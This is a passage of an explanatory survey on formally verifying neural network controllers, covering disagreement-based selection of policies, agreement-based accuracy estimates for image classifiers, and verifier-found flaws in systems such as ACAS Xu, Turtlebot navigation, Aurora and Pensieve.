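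In Cartpole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4 in training, and from 2.4 to 10 or from −10 to −2.4 in the new conditions. The cart always started near the middle. The laws of motion are the same everywhere on a platform, so a policy that ignored the cart's position would still have worked. But 11 of the 16 policies failed, usually scoring below 100 in runs that could last 500 steps. The method kept three policies, all from the five that succeeded.

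In Mountain Car, a policy must drive a car out of a valley to a flag. The new conditions moved the flag further up the hill and started the car on the other side of the valley, rolling quickly the wrong way. Only four of the 16 policies failed. The paper reports that selection kept five policies, all good, but its appendix shows that each version of the selection rule kept three. The five are the policies that at least one version kept.

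Aurora, a controller that other teams have also verified, sets how fast a computer sends data into a network. Its 30 inputs are three statistics about delays and lost packets for each of the last ten time steps. The policies were trained with starting rates of 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, then tested in new conditions, with starting rates of two to eight times the capacity on a link that could store very few waiting packets. Nine of 16 policies failed, and the method kept three good ones, including the best. The first four it dropped were the four worst. Training reward was a poorer guide, since the best policy in the new conditions had scored lower in training than at least one other policy. The method still worked when the team drew the new conditions from two bell-shaped distributions instead of a uniform one. In a second pool of 16 policies, trained on longer runs, five failed,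 and again every policy the method kept was good.

The fourth task is simple arithmetic, which neural networks are surprisingly bad at outside their training range. Each network received ten numbers between −10 and 10 and learned to add the first two and ignore the others. The new domain ran from −1,000 to 1,000. Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks and made a pool from the five with the smallest worst-case errors on the new domain and the five with the largest. The method kept three of the good five, including the best. (A later passage lists network 9 among the survivors in place of network 10. By the paper's own numbering, network 9 is one of the bad five, so this is presumably a slip.)

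| Pool | Networks | Failed in new conditions | Kept | Failures among those kept | Chance that random picks do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
| Aurora, short training runs | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6% |
| Aurora, long training runs | 16 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 29% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated. For Cartpole, there are 560 ways to pick three of the 16 policies, and only ten include no bad policies, which gives 1.8 percent. Only the Cartpole result would be striking by itself. But luck is not a serious explanation for all five results together, because it would produce them only about once in 200,000 tries. If Mountain Car is counted as having three survivors instead of five, its figure rises to 39 percent and the combined chance rises to about one in 93,000.

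With these totals, the likelihood ratios can be estimated from real results instead of the invented pass rates used earlier. Counting only the first Aurora pool, the four tasks included 29 networks that generalized and 29 that did not. The method kept 14 of the networks that generalized and none of the others. By the rule of three, zero out of 29 is compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 10 percent, so survival multiplies the odds that a network generalizes by roughly five or more. Elimination is much weaker evidence and only halves the odds, because the method also eliminated 15 networks that generalized. These figures are rough, since the networks in one pool affect each other's scores.

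Amir and colleagues worried that Mountain Car was too easy because 12 of the 16 policies were good, so they ran the selection again on smaller pools. They kept all four bad policies and tried every possible choice of a smaller number of good ones. The next table gives the chance that a policy picked at random from the policies left after selection is good. The "largest gap" rule ranks the policies by score, finds the biggest jump between neighbouring scores, and drops every policy above it.

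| Pool | Before selection | After dropping quarters | After the largest-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 4 bad | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 good, 4 bad | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 good, 4 bad | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 2 good, 4 bad | 33% | 54% | 63% |

Selection helped in every case, but it did not always remove all the bad policies. With six good policies and four bad ones, dropping quarters left at least one bad survivor in 375 of the 924 pools. Survival multiplied the odds that a policy was good by almost ten in the top row, but by only 2.4 in the bottom row. The evidence gets weaker as good policies become rarer, which is when engineers would need it most.

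Yet the method did best on Cartpole, where more than two thirds of the policies were bad. The number of bad policies seems to matter less than how much they resemble each other. Amir and colleagues checked this among the networks that the method had dropped. In Cartpole, the average PDT was 4 between good policies and 8.4 between bad ones. In Mountain Car it was 1.4 and 2.1, and in the first Aurora pool 20.7 and 26.2. Good networks were more alike than bad ones in every pool, as the hypothesis predicts, but they were not "all alike", since the average PDT between them was only 21 to 63 percent lower.

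### What the verifier adds to cheaper searches

Using a verifier to measure disagreement between networks takes a lot of computation. Cartpole required 48,000 queries, Mountain Car 10,080, Aurora 24,000 and arithmetic 2,295. Most of the arithmetic queries finished within an hour, but the longest took almost 14 hours, and 12 of the Aurora queries reached their 12-hour time limit. The networks were also tiny, with 48 hidden neurons in each Cartpole and Aurora policy and 30 in each arithmetic network.

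Some of this computation was probably avoidable. The Cartpole total works out to 200 queries for each pair on each side of the platform, presumably because the team tested every threshold in a grid. Binary search can find one threshold among 200 in about eight queries. Verifiers have also improved, and the tools in VNN-COMP 2026 had to answer queries about much larger networks within minutes.

The more important question is whether this requires a verifier. A PDT is the solution to a maximization problem, and there are much faster ways to search for a maximum. These methods can miss the maximum, but they cannot overstate it, because any difference they find is real. Amir and colleagues tried three kinds of substitute for the verifier.

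The first was gradient search, which moves the input in the direction that increases the disagreement. On the first Aurora pool, a single step found the same PDT as the verifier for 70 of the 120 pairs, and a search with many steps found it for 104. On the second pool, a single step was enough for 111 pairs. When the method dropped policies a quarter at a time, as in the main experiments, only good policies survived in both pools with these approximate PDTs. The largest-gap rule left a bad policy in the first pool. Gradient search did much worse on Cartpole and Mountain Car, where every selection rule left bad policies among the survivors. For 47 of the 120 Mountain Car pairs, it could not find both kinds of input that the two-sided distance measure requires. As the paper describes them, the searches start from the centre of the domain. Restarting from many random points is a common way to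 strengthen such a search, and it might have brought the results closer to the verifier's.

The second, simpler substitute was to draw 1,000 random inputs from the new domain and use the largest disagreement found on them as the PDT. With the rule that drops quarters, it left the same three survivors as the verifier on Cartpole and also matched the verifier's survivors on the second Aurora pool. On arithmetic, the largest-gap rule kept all five good networks and no bad ones with the sampled PDTs, but only four of the good ones with the verifier's exact PDTs. Sampling let bad policies through on Mountain Car and the first Aurora pool. On Mountain Car, more than a third of the pairs never pushed left on any of the 1,000 inputs, so half of the distance measure was missing.

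Random sampling did as well as the verifier on three of the five pools, with a tiny fraction of the computation. This is probably because the method depends on the ranking of the scores, not their exact values, so it doesn't matter if every PDT is somewhat too low. The verifier's clearest wins came on Cartpole and Mountain Car, the two tasks with a distance measure that is easy to encode as constraints for a verifier but hard for the other methods to handle. It is unclear how the methods would have compared with a plain difference on all the tasks.

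The third substitute did not use PDTs. For Cartpole, Amir and colleagues formed all 560 possible trios of policies and measured how much the outputs of each trio varied over 10,000 random inputs. The trio with the lowest variance included a policy that fails on the new platforms. Sampling was probably not the problem, since 1,000 random inputs had been enough for the main method on the same task. A search for the trio that agrees most can select any small group that happens to agree, while the disagreement score compares each policy with the entire pool, using its worst disagreement with each of the others.

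Only a verifier can prove an upper limit on the disagreement. If one surviving network is known to be good, this limit also bounds the error of the others, because a network within 0.2 of a correct output is at most 0.2 off. The selection method doesn't use this, but an engineer could, for example when replacing a trusted controller with a retrained one.

### When networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement and agreement are not equally informative. Suppose there is one correct output y for an input. The distance between two outputs can't be more than the sum of their distances from y:

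|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ |N₁(x) − y| + |N₂(x) − y|

If two networks' outputs differ by δ, at least one must be wrong by δ/2 or more, regardless of how their errors are related. But two networks that agree perfectly can both be wrong by any amount, so inferring correctness from agreement depends entirely on the assumption that independent networks make different mistakes.

This assumption is doubtful in some cases, because the networks in a pool share their training data, design and training method, and differ only in their random seed. The method can detect mistakes that depend on the seed, which occur when training leaves open which of several rules a network will learn (underspecification), but not mistakes that the shared data lead every network to make. For example, the digit classifier described earlier learned colour instead of shape, and other networks trained on the same green and red digits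 would very probably do the same. They would then agree on the wrong answers for the images with swapped colours.

When bad policies share a mistake, the method can remove the good policies instead. Suppose the robot's pool consists of ReLU(x), f, and a policy similar to f that reverses at 1.2 metres per second when the gap is three metres. Their disagreement scores are 4.1, 2.1 and 2.2, so the method first removes ReLU(x), the only good policy. Something like this may have happened in the smaller Mountain Car pools, where agreement among the four bad policies could give the two good ones higher disagreement scores.

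The assumption can also fail when a problem has more than one right answer. Amir and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their approach can't recognize a good policy with an unusual strategy. This may partly explain why the method dropped two of the five good Cartpole policies, four of the seven good Aurora policies in the first pool and two of the five good arithmetic networks. Those losses do little harm to someone who needs just one good policy, but they mean that a high disagreement score can't be used as grounds for declaring a particular policy unsafe.

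Some of the waste probably also arises because the PDT is an open-loop measure, while success at Cartpole or Aurora depends on whole runs. A policy can get a bad score for one odd decision in a corner of the box that no run reaches. Each corner of Aurora's box combines extreme values from 30 separate ranges, and few of those combinations are likely to occur on a real network.

Engineers also have to know the input ranges beforehand. Amir and colleagues point out that translating "heavy congestion" into limits on Aurora's inputs takes networking expertise, and that the task is harder if the inputs come from another neural network. For some of their domains, they took the ranges from simulations of the trained policies, which is reasonable in an experiment but meant running the policies before verification. The new test conditions also lay within the chosen domains, so the results don't show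 how the selected networks would perform on inputs outside those domains.

The arithmetic result deserves less weight than the others because of how the team chose the networks. They kept the five best and five worst of 50 and left out the 40 in between, which would have been the hardest to sort. They also needed results on the new domain to make this choice, which a real user would not have.

Amir and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the selected networks are correct or will generalize. A verifier proves each PDT, but the inference from PDTs to generalization is statistical and rests on a few dozen networks. No other team seems to have repeated the experiment on new tasks or larger networks since 2024, so the evidence still comes from the method's inventors.

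### Disagreement in image classifiers

Researchers have also studied the link between disagreement and error in much larger networks, using samples instead of proofs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds and counted how often the two gave different answers on new images. If both classifiers are wrong on a share ε of the images, the disagreement rate could be anything from 0, if they make the same mistakes, to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. The measured rate was close to ε. On standard image collections, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, even for classifiers that got half the images wrong. Researchers can therefore estimate the error rate on new images without knowing the correct answers.

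Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the collection of networks is calibrated. Suppose that 80 percent of training runs produce a network that labels a certain kind of image "cat", and 20 percent produce one that labels it "dog". Calibration means that 80 percent of such images really are cats and 20 percent are dogs. A random network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two random networks disagree with the same probability, because the second network's answer has the same chances of being "cat" or "dog" as the truth. If every network gives the same wrong answer, the disagreement is zero but the error is 100 percent, and the collection is as badly calibrated as it can be. Calibration therefore excludes shared mistakes, or at least keeps them in balance.

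The theorem also applies to new distributions, provided the calibration holds on them. To test whether it does, Jiang and colleagues used photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training networks on one style and testing them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve pairs of training and test styles. The exceptions were training on photos and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photos.

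Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the reasoning is circular. Disagreement can be known to equal error on new data only if the networks are known to be calibrated on that data, and checking this requires the correct answers that the method is meant to avoid needing. It is also not safe to assume that calibration carries over, because in their experiments it got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on data from the training distribution. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the error rate is high and people most want to know it. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about the circularity to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of this criticism.

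A partial answer came from a team that overlaps with the first. Earlier work had found that for many kinds of shift, a classifier's accuracy on the new data follows from its accuracy on the old data by a straight line, once both are on a suitable scale. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that agreement between pairs of networks often follows a straight line too, and that it is nearly the same line:

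Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Measuring agreement between networks doesn't require correct answers, so anyone with unlabelled new images can fit the slope a and intercept b to the agreement rates, then use them to predict accuracy. For one remake of a well-known image collection, agreement gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 95 percent accuracy on the old images should then score about 88.6 percent on the new ones. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.9 percent.

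Baek and colleagues tested this on hundreds of networks. On eight shifts where the points lay close to a line, their best method's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 to 9 for plain disagreement. Their method does better because it measures how agreement changes between the old and new data, then applies the same change to accuracy, which is known for the old data.

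The line is an observed regularity, not a theorem, and the team doesn't claim that it is universal. It holds for neural networks but not for several other kinds of classifier, where agreement follows a different line from accuracy. On images of cancer tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line well, and the average error of the estimates rose to about five points. Because the two patterns failed together in these experiments, a user who plots the agreement rates and sees no line has a sign that the estimates may be unreliable, without needing any correct answers. The verifier-based selection has no comparable warning sign, since a pool whose members all share a mistake looks just like a pool that has generalized.

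However, these estimates require samples from the new distribution, while a PDT requires only a range for each input. This is a bigger obstacle for policies than for classifiers, because collecting the inputs means running the policy. The estimates also concern average accuracy. A classifier that is right on 88 percent of new images may still fail on every image of one rare kind, and the average would not show which kind.

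## Case reports of flaws that verifiers found in trained policies

Selection by disagreement needs no rule about good behaviour, but most teams that apply verifiers to trained policies start from such a rule and use the verifier to search for a violation. They usually find one, often in policies that did well in training. A violation's value as evidence about new conditions depends on whether the input lay outside the training conditions, whether anyone saw the failure in operation, and whether ordinary tests would have found it.

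### A collision-avoidance system for drones

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, the drone version of a family of collision-avoidance systems under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises a drone (the "ownship") how to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. Its designers computed a large table of the best advice for each situation, and researchers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs. The previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which leaves the drone's course unrestricted.

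Verification of these networks began in 2017, when Katz and colleagues introduced the solver Reluplex. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes that work as confirming intuitive rules about single decisions, such as advising a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) used Reluplex to find whole regions of inputs where the advice is safe, along with some wrong decisions that domain experts confirmed. Other rules failed on many networks. For example, 34 of the 45 networks break the rule about distant, slower intruders.

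These are all open-loop properties. Advice to turn away doesn't help a drone that is too slow to get out of the way, and a second later another network may give different advice. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore added the equations of flight and proved closed-loop safety for HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. The analysis took 227 processor-hours and covered one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

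### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) let the speeds vary over the full ranges used in training, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. The top speed is slightly faster than sound. Their other assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than ten nautical miles (60,760 feet) apart. Coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left counts as a collision.

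The search runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small pieces, according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, the last advice, and whether they were at the same altitude throughout. On the coarsest grid this gives 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For one piece, calculate exactly where the aircraft were a second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear once the advice is fixed.
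3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have given that advice.
4. Repeat, one second at a time. If a chain of states reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, a permitted start leads to a collision. If every chain dies out, none does.

Step 3 would be impossible with infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran changed the system to round each state to a grid before passing it to the networks. The program can then run networks of any size or design on every possible input. Because of the rounding, a chain may not correspond to a collision in the original system, so they replay its starting state there. If that run ends safely, they make the grid finer and search again.

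The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one of these collisions, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to escape.

Another collision is more worrying because the system's advice causes it. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second comes up behind a drone flying at 114. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both kept flying straight. But after seven seconds the system advises a right turn, and it keeps the drone turning right for the remaining 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems, the number of simulated collisions with and without the system, can look good even if the system causes some collisions.

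In one counterexample, the advice flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump led to the collision. They did not run the original table on the same encounters, so it is unclear which failures came from the table and which from its compression into networks.

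Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried the proof again with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a real collision at 964, where the aircraft ended up 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit.

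The proof covers only the rounded system, and Bak and Tran warn that the original may still be unsafe at the same speeds. Engineers could remove this difference by building the rounding step into the drone. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. At closing speeds of up to 2,400 feet per second, two aircraft can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Known methods can cover the time between checks, but this proof doesn't use them. The proof also covers the speeds at which it is least needed, since few drones fly at 1,000 feet per second.

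### The same encounters in simulation

Bak and Tran also compared their search with plain simulation. Under the same ideal assumptions, they drew random starting states from the full range of operating conditions and ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with their altitudes converging.

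| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search (ft/s) | 882 | 964 |

When the aircraft were at the same altitude, about one simulated encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision, so ordinary testing would have revealed that the system can fail. When their altitudes were converging, the rate was about one in 21 million, and a single batch had only a 7 percent chance of containing a collision. Even 150 million runs missed the extreme speeds. The slowest intruder in any simulated same-altitude collision flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. Uniform random sampling is a weak test, though, and a simulation that steers towards near misses,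 as adaptive stress testing does, would probably have come closer.

The earlier evaluation, which included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, estimated the collision risk at about one in 10,000 encounters, but it could not separate the effects of noise from faults in the system. The backward search can separate them because the collisions it finds occur with perfect sensing.

All of these collisions lie within the ranges of speed, distance and angle on which the networks were trained. They show that the system fails in rare cases, but they are not evidence that it fails when conditions shift. A shift could still make them matter more, for instance if slow drones moved into airspace with many fast jets. Bak and Tran reproduced the collisions using the equations of flight, not real aircraft. The networks are also an early prototype, so the results may not apply to later versions of ACAS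 Xu.

### Choosing among 780 robot policies

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studied the Turtlebot 3, a wheeled robot less than 20 centimetres tall that has to reach a target without a map. Its policy receives seven laser distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the direction and distance of the target. It can move forward five centimetres or turn 30 degrees left or right. The team trained policies in simulation with three standard algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 780 that reached the target in at least 96 percent of training runs. Those results gave no reason to prefer one policy over another.

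The team then checked six rules for each policy. Three are meant to prevent collisions. If an obstacle is closer than 18.5 centimetres straight ahead, or slightly to the left or right, and the robot has room to turn, it must not drive forward. The other three forbid endless loops, in which the robot alternates between right and left turns or spins in a full circle. A full circle takes twelve decisions, so the verifier must analyse twelve linked copies of the network. To keep this manageable, the team matched the turning angle to the spacing of the laser beams, so that each turn shifts the old readings by one position and adds only one new reading.

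Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one collision rule, and 778 broke at least one of the six rules. The two that broke none were both trained with PPO. The team also measured overcaution by searching for the shortest distance to an obstacle at which a policy would still move forward. For one of these two policies, that distance was 42 centimetres. For the other it was 88, which could keep it from reaching a target close to a wall.

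To see whether a cheaper method would do, the team also searched for collision violations with a gradient attack, a form of gradient search.

| Training algorithm | Policies | Policies breaking a collision rule | Violations found by the verifier | Violations found by the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 765 | 405 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 761 | 671 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 600 | 345 |
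| Total | 780 | 752 | 2,126 | 1,421 |

The attack missed a third of the violations, but it was not a strong attack. As in the disagreement experiments, it started only from the centre of the input domain. The target's direction ranges from 0 to 1, so the attack's 40 steps of 0.01 could not reach either end.

A policy can succeed in 96 percent of runs and still drive into an obstacle it could avoid. The verifier may choose any combination of readings in the domain. Amir and colleagues reasonably justify this by saying that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles, but a well-trained robot rarely gets within 18.5 centimetres of an obstacle. The individual readings are ordinary, so the failures most likely come from rare combinations within the training conditions, as with ACAS Xu.

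The collision violations are confident mistakes, because Amir and colleagues counted one only if the score for driving forward beat the alternatives by more than a set margin. They set the margin so that three quarters of the policies' ordinary decisions fall below it. This makes the counterexamples more convincing, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence, because a policy that passed may still drive into an obstacle when the scores are closer. The loops also depend on the team's decision to make the policies trained with Reinforce and PPO always take the most likely action. Those methods produce policies that pick actions at random according to learned probabilities, and a robot that kept some randomness would sooner or later break out of a loop.

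The team reproduced some of the collisions and loops on a physical Turtlebot, which few other verification studies have done. They give no counts, so it is unclear how often the rejected policies fail in practice or whether the two policies that passed do better. The rules are also so strict that 778 of 780 policies fail them, so failing barely changes the odds that a particular policy is bad.

The team saved each policy at five stages of training and found that some policies obeyed a rule against spinning at one stage but broke it at a later one. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A proof for one version of a policy is therefore a poor guide to the next version, even when the training conditions stay the same.

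### Controllers for computer networks

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues cite distribution shift as their motive. They note that engineers train network controllers in artificial environments and then expect them to work on the real internet, where no guarantee from training applies. Their tool, whiRL, checks sequences of decisions. It links k copies of the policy's network, requires each copy's input to follow from the one before, and uses a verifier to search for a run that reaches a bad state or never reaches a good one. If no such run exists, the rule holds for runs of up to k steps, but the result doesn't cover longer runs.

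Researchers applied the verification tool whiRL to Aurora, the sending-rate controller from the disagreement experiments; Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to the computers in a cluster.

| System | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, don't keep the same rate forever | No violation up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually send faster | Violated |
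| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, slow down at once | Violated |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, slow down eventually | No violation up to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | On a fast connection, don't show the whole video at the lowest quality | Violated |
| Pensieve | On a slow connection, don't keep choosing higher qualities | No violation up to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | If the cluster is full, start no small job | Violated |
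| DeepRM | If the cluster is full, start no large job | Violated |

Two more rules for DeepRM require it to start a job when there is room. One held and the other failed, but the paper is inconsistent about which one.

In Aurora's worst violation, latency is close to its minimum and no packets are lost, yet the controller keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Pensieve's violations occur on videos of 12 to 36 seconds. The first four seconds play at the default quality, which is the second lowest, and the rest plays at the lowest, even though each piece downloads faster than it plays. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the cause is Pensieve's reward, which heavily penalises pauses in the video. When they checked Aurora and Pensieve at several stages of training, the rules that held at the end had held almost from the start. Aurora's other rules failed at every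 stage, which suggests that more training of the same kind would not have helped.

The Aurora violation is probably not a failure outside the training conditions either, since a quiet network with low latency is not unusual. The failure may be rare, though, because the verifier can choose any tiny fluctuations in latency that fit the rule, including patterns that a real network might never produce. The flaw did not show up in ordinary scores, since the version of Aurora that the team checked earned about as much reward as the original.

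The team verified a modified version of Aurora because the verifier could not handle the original's smooth activation functions. They replaced these with ReLUs and retrained the network. They also trained deterministic versions of Pensieve and DeepRM. They advise taking the violations "with a grain of salt", partly because some of the real systems have hand-written checks that override the network. The failures occurred in the verifier's model of these variants, not on a live network.

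Dethise, Canini and Narodytska's *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021) also confirmed by proof a flaw in the policy that Pensieve's own developers trained. Other researchers had noticed in recorded sessions that Pensieve hardly ever chose certain qualities, such as 1,200 kilobits per second, even when they seemed ideal. Dethise and colleagues used a solver to search for any input on which the network rates 1,200 highest when the last four measurements of connection speed are exactly 1,200. No such input exists. Pensieve still picks 1,200 occasionally, only because it chooses at random according to the network's probabilities.

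Ordinary observation had already suggested this problem, and the proof then established it for a precisely defined set of inputs. Dethise and colleagues state the result for all inputs in their introduction, but the proof they describe depends on the condition on connection speed.

They also found that in two test situations, the network's decision stayed the same whatever permitted values the sizes of the next pieces of video took, even when the next piece at 750 kilobits per second was as large as the one at 4,300. This finding might matter more under shift. A policy can safely ignore an input that hardly varies in training, but it may then do badly on videos where that input does vary. The proof covers only the two situations, so it gives testers something to check but does not establish a failure.

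Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, object that earlier work on such controllers checked small neighbourhoods of inputs that an expert had to pick by hand. (This is a little harsh on whiRL, whose packet-loss rules cover every case in which latency stays close to its minimum and the sender transmits at least twice as many packets as arrive.) Their tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the same policy on related inputs. One rule they check is monotonicity: if packet loss rises and everything else stays the same, the sending rate must not rise by more than a small tolerance. Formally, for every input x in the operating range and every permitted increase s in the loss,

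π(x + s) − π(x) ≤ d

where π is the policy and d the tolerance. Nobody has to know the correct sending rate for any input, which is useful because in reinforcement learning usually nobody does. The team applied the tool to Aurora, Pensieve and CMARS, a controller for wireless networks. They report counterexamples that are neither obvious nor trivial in practice, and that checks around single points could easily miss.

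### Formal rules on sampled runs

Some work called verification contains no proof over a set of inputs. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) take the position of a regulator who can watch a robot but not inspect its software. They write rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time. One rule requires a racing kart that leaves the track to return within 60 time steps. A program then scores recorded runs by how clearly they meet or break each rule, which makes the method stress testing with precisely stated rules. Even if all 100 runs in their racing experiment had met the rules, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

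A Mario Kart racing policy often broke the rules, so its developers changed the reward and retrained it. They did the same with a Turtlebot policy. The table gives the share of runs that met each rule.

| Task | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Keep below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Racing | Return to the track in time | 8% | 99% |
| Racing | Don't accelerate in sharp turns | 87% | 95% |
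| Robot | No long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot | Reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% |
| Robot | Don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

Sakano and colleagues give the average gain as 43.8 percent, but the figures in the table average 39.5 percentage points, apparently because the paper in one place mistakenly gives the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27. It is also hard to tell how much the rules contributed to the gain, because the first robot policy was undertrained, as the team acknowledges, and the second had a few hundred more training episodes as well as a new reward.

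The racing runs all took place on the training track, so they provide no evidence about new conditions. The trial on a physical Turtlebot is a better test. Both policies reached the goal in a smaller arena at half speed. The retrained policy took the smoother path, but it turned more often than it had in simulation. The team reports no counts from this trial, but a proof based on the simulator's equations would miss this kind of change in behaviour between the simulator and the physical robot.

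### Repairing a policy after a failed proof

When a safety proof fails, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy further on the verifier's counterexamples. The policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. On a version of the Mountain Car task, the further training made the policy provably safe in 53 of 60 attempts.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) object in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that retraining changes a policy everywhere and can introduce new failures. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. It follows boxes of reachable states forward in time until one touches an unsafe state, then searches for a different action that would avoid the danger. If there is none, for example because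 a car is already going too fast to brake in time, it goes back a step and tries to change an earlier action. ReachECO changes only the cells it needs to. The team used it to repair controllers for cruise control, docking and driving.

A failed proof of this kind is weaker evidence than the counterexamples from ACAS Xu, because the boxes are larger than the true sets of reachable states and can include unsafe states that the controller would never reach. Kresse and colleagues stress that failing to certify a controller doesn't show that it is unsafe. Bak and Tran avoided this problem by replaying each suspected collision on the original system.

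A local patch doesn't change the controller's behaviour outside the domain covered by the proof, so any weakness in unfamiliar conditions remains. Further training may improve or worsen behaviour in those conditions, and the new proof cannot show which.

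## Trials of verified controllers on real vehicles

A closed-loop proof depends on a model of the environment. The most direct way to find out how much errors in that model matter is to run the proved controller on a real machine and count the failures. Few teams have done this, and the Turtlebot team gave no totals. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did count failures in *Case Study*. They trained steering controllers for a small racing car in simulation, tried to prove each one safe, and then ran twelve of them on the real car, including some they had failed to prove safe.

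### A proof about a car in a hallway

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its track here is a square of hallways. The throttle is fixed, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and a neural network controller steers by up to 15 degrees either way. The network receives readings ten times a second from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 1,081 rays. The twelve controllers use only 21 of those rays.

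The environment model has one part for the car's motion and one for the scanner. If a wall is at distance d and a ray leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to that wall, the reading is

d / cos φ

Rays that run nearly parallel to a wall are a problem for the verifier. With a wall one metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 3 millimetres at φ = 10°, but by 27 centimetres at φ = 75°. For these rays, even slight uncertainty about the car's heading therefore makes the network's input much more uncertain. A ray near a corner may also hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both cases.

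The specification is that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during the next seven seconds. That is long enough to reach top speed, take one corner and get about halfway down the next hallway. The verifier, Verisig, computes sets that enclose every state the car could reach. These sets also include states the car cannot reach, and this excess builds up over 70 steering decisions.

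When the excess caused a proof to fail, the team cut the starting strip into smaller pieces and tried again. They began with half-centimetre pieces, which required 40 proofs, then went to two millimetres (100 proofs) and one millimetre (200). Five controllers passed with half-centimetre pieces and two more with two-millimetre pieces. Four had not passed after ten hours on the one-millimetre pieces, and the tool crashed on the remaining controller.

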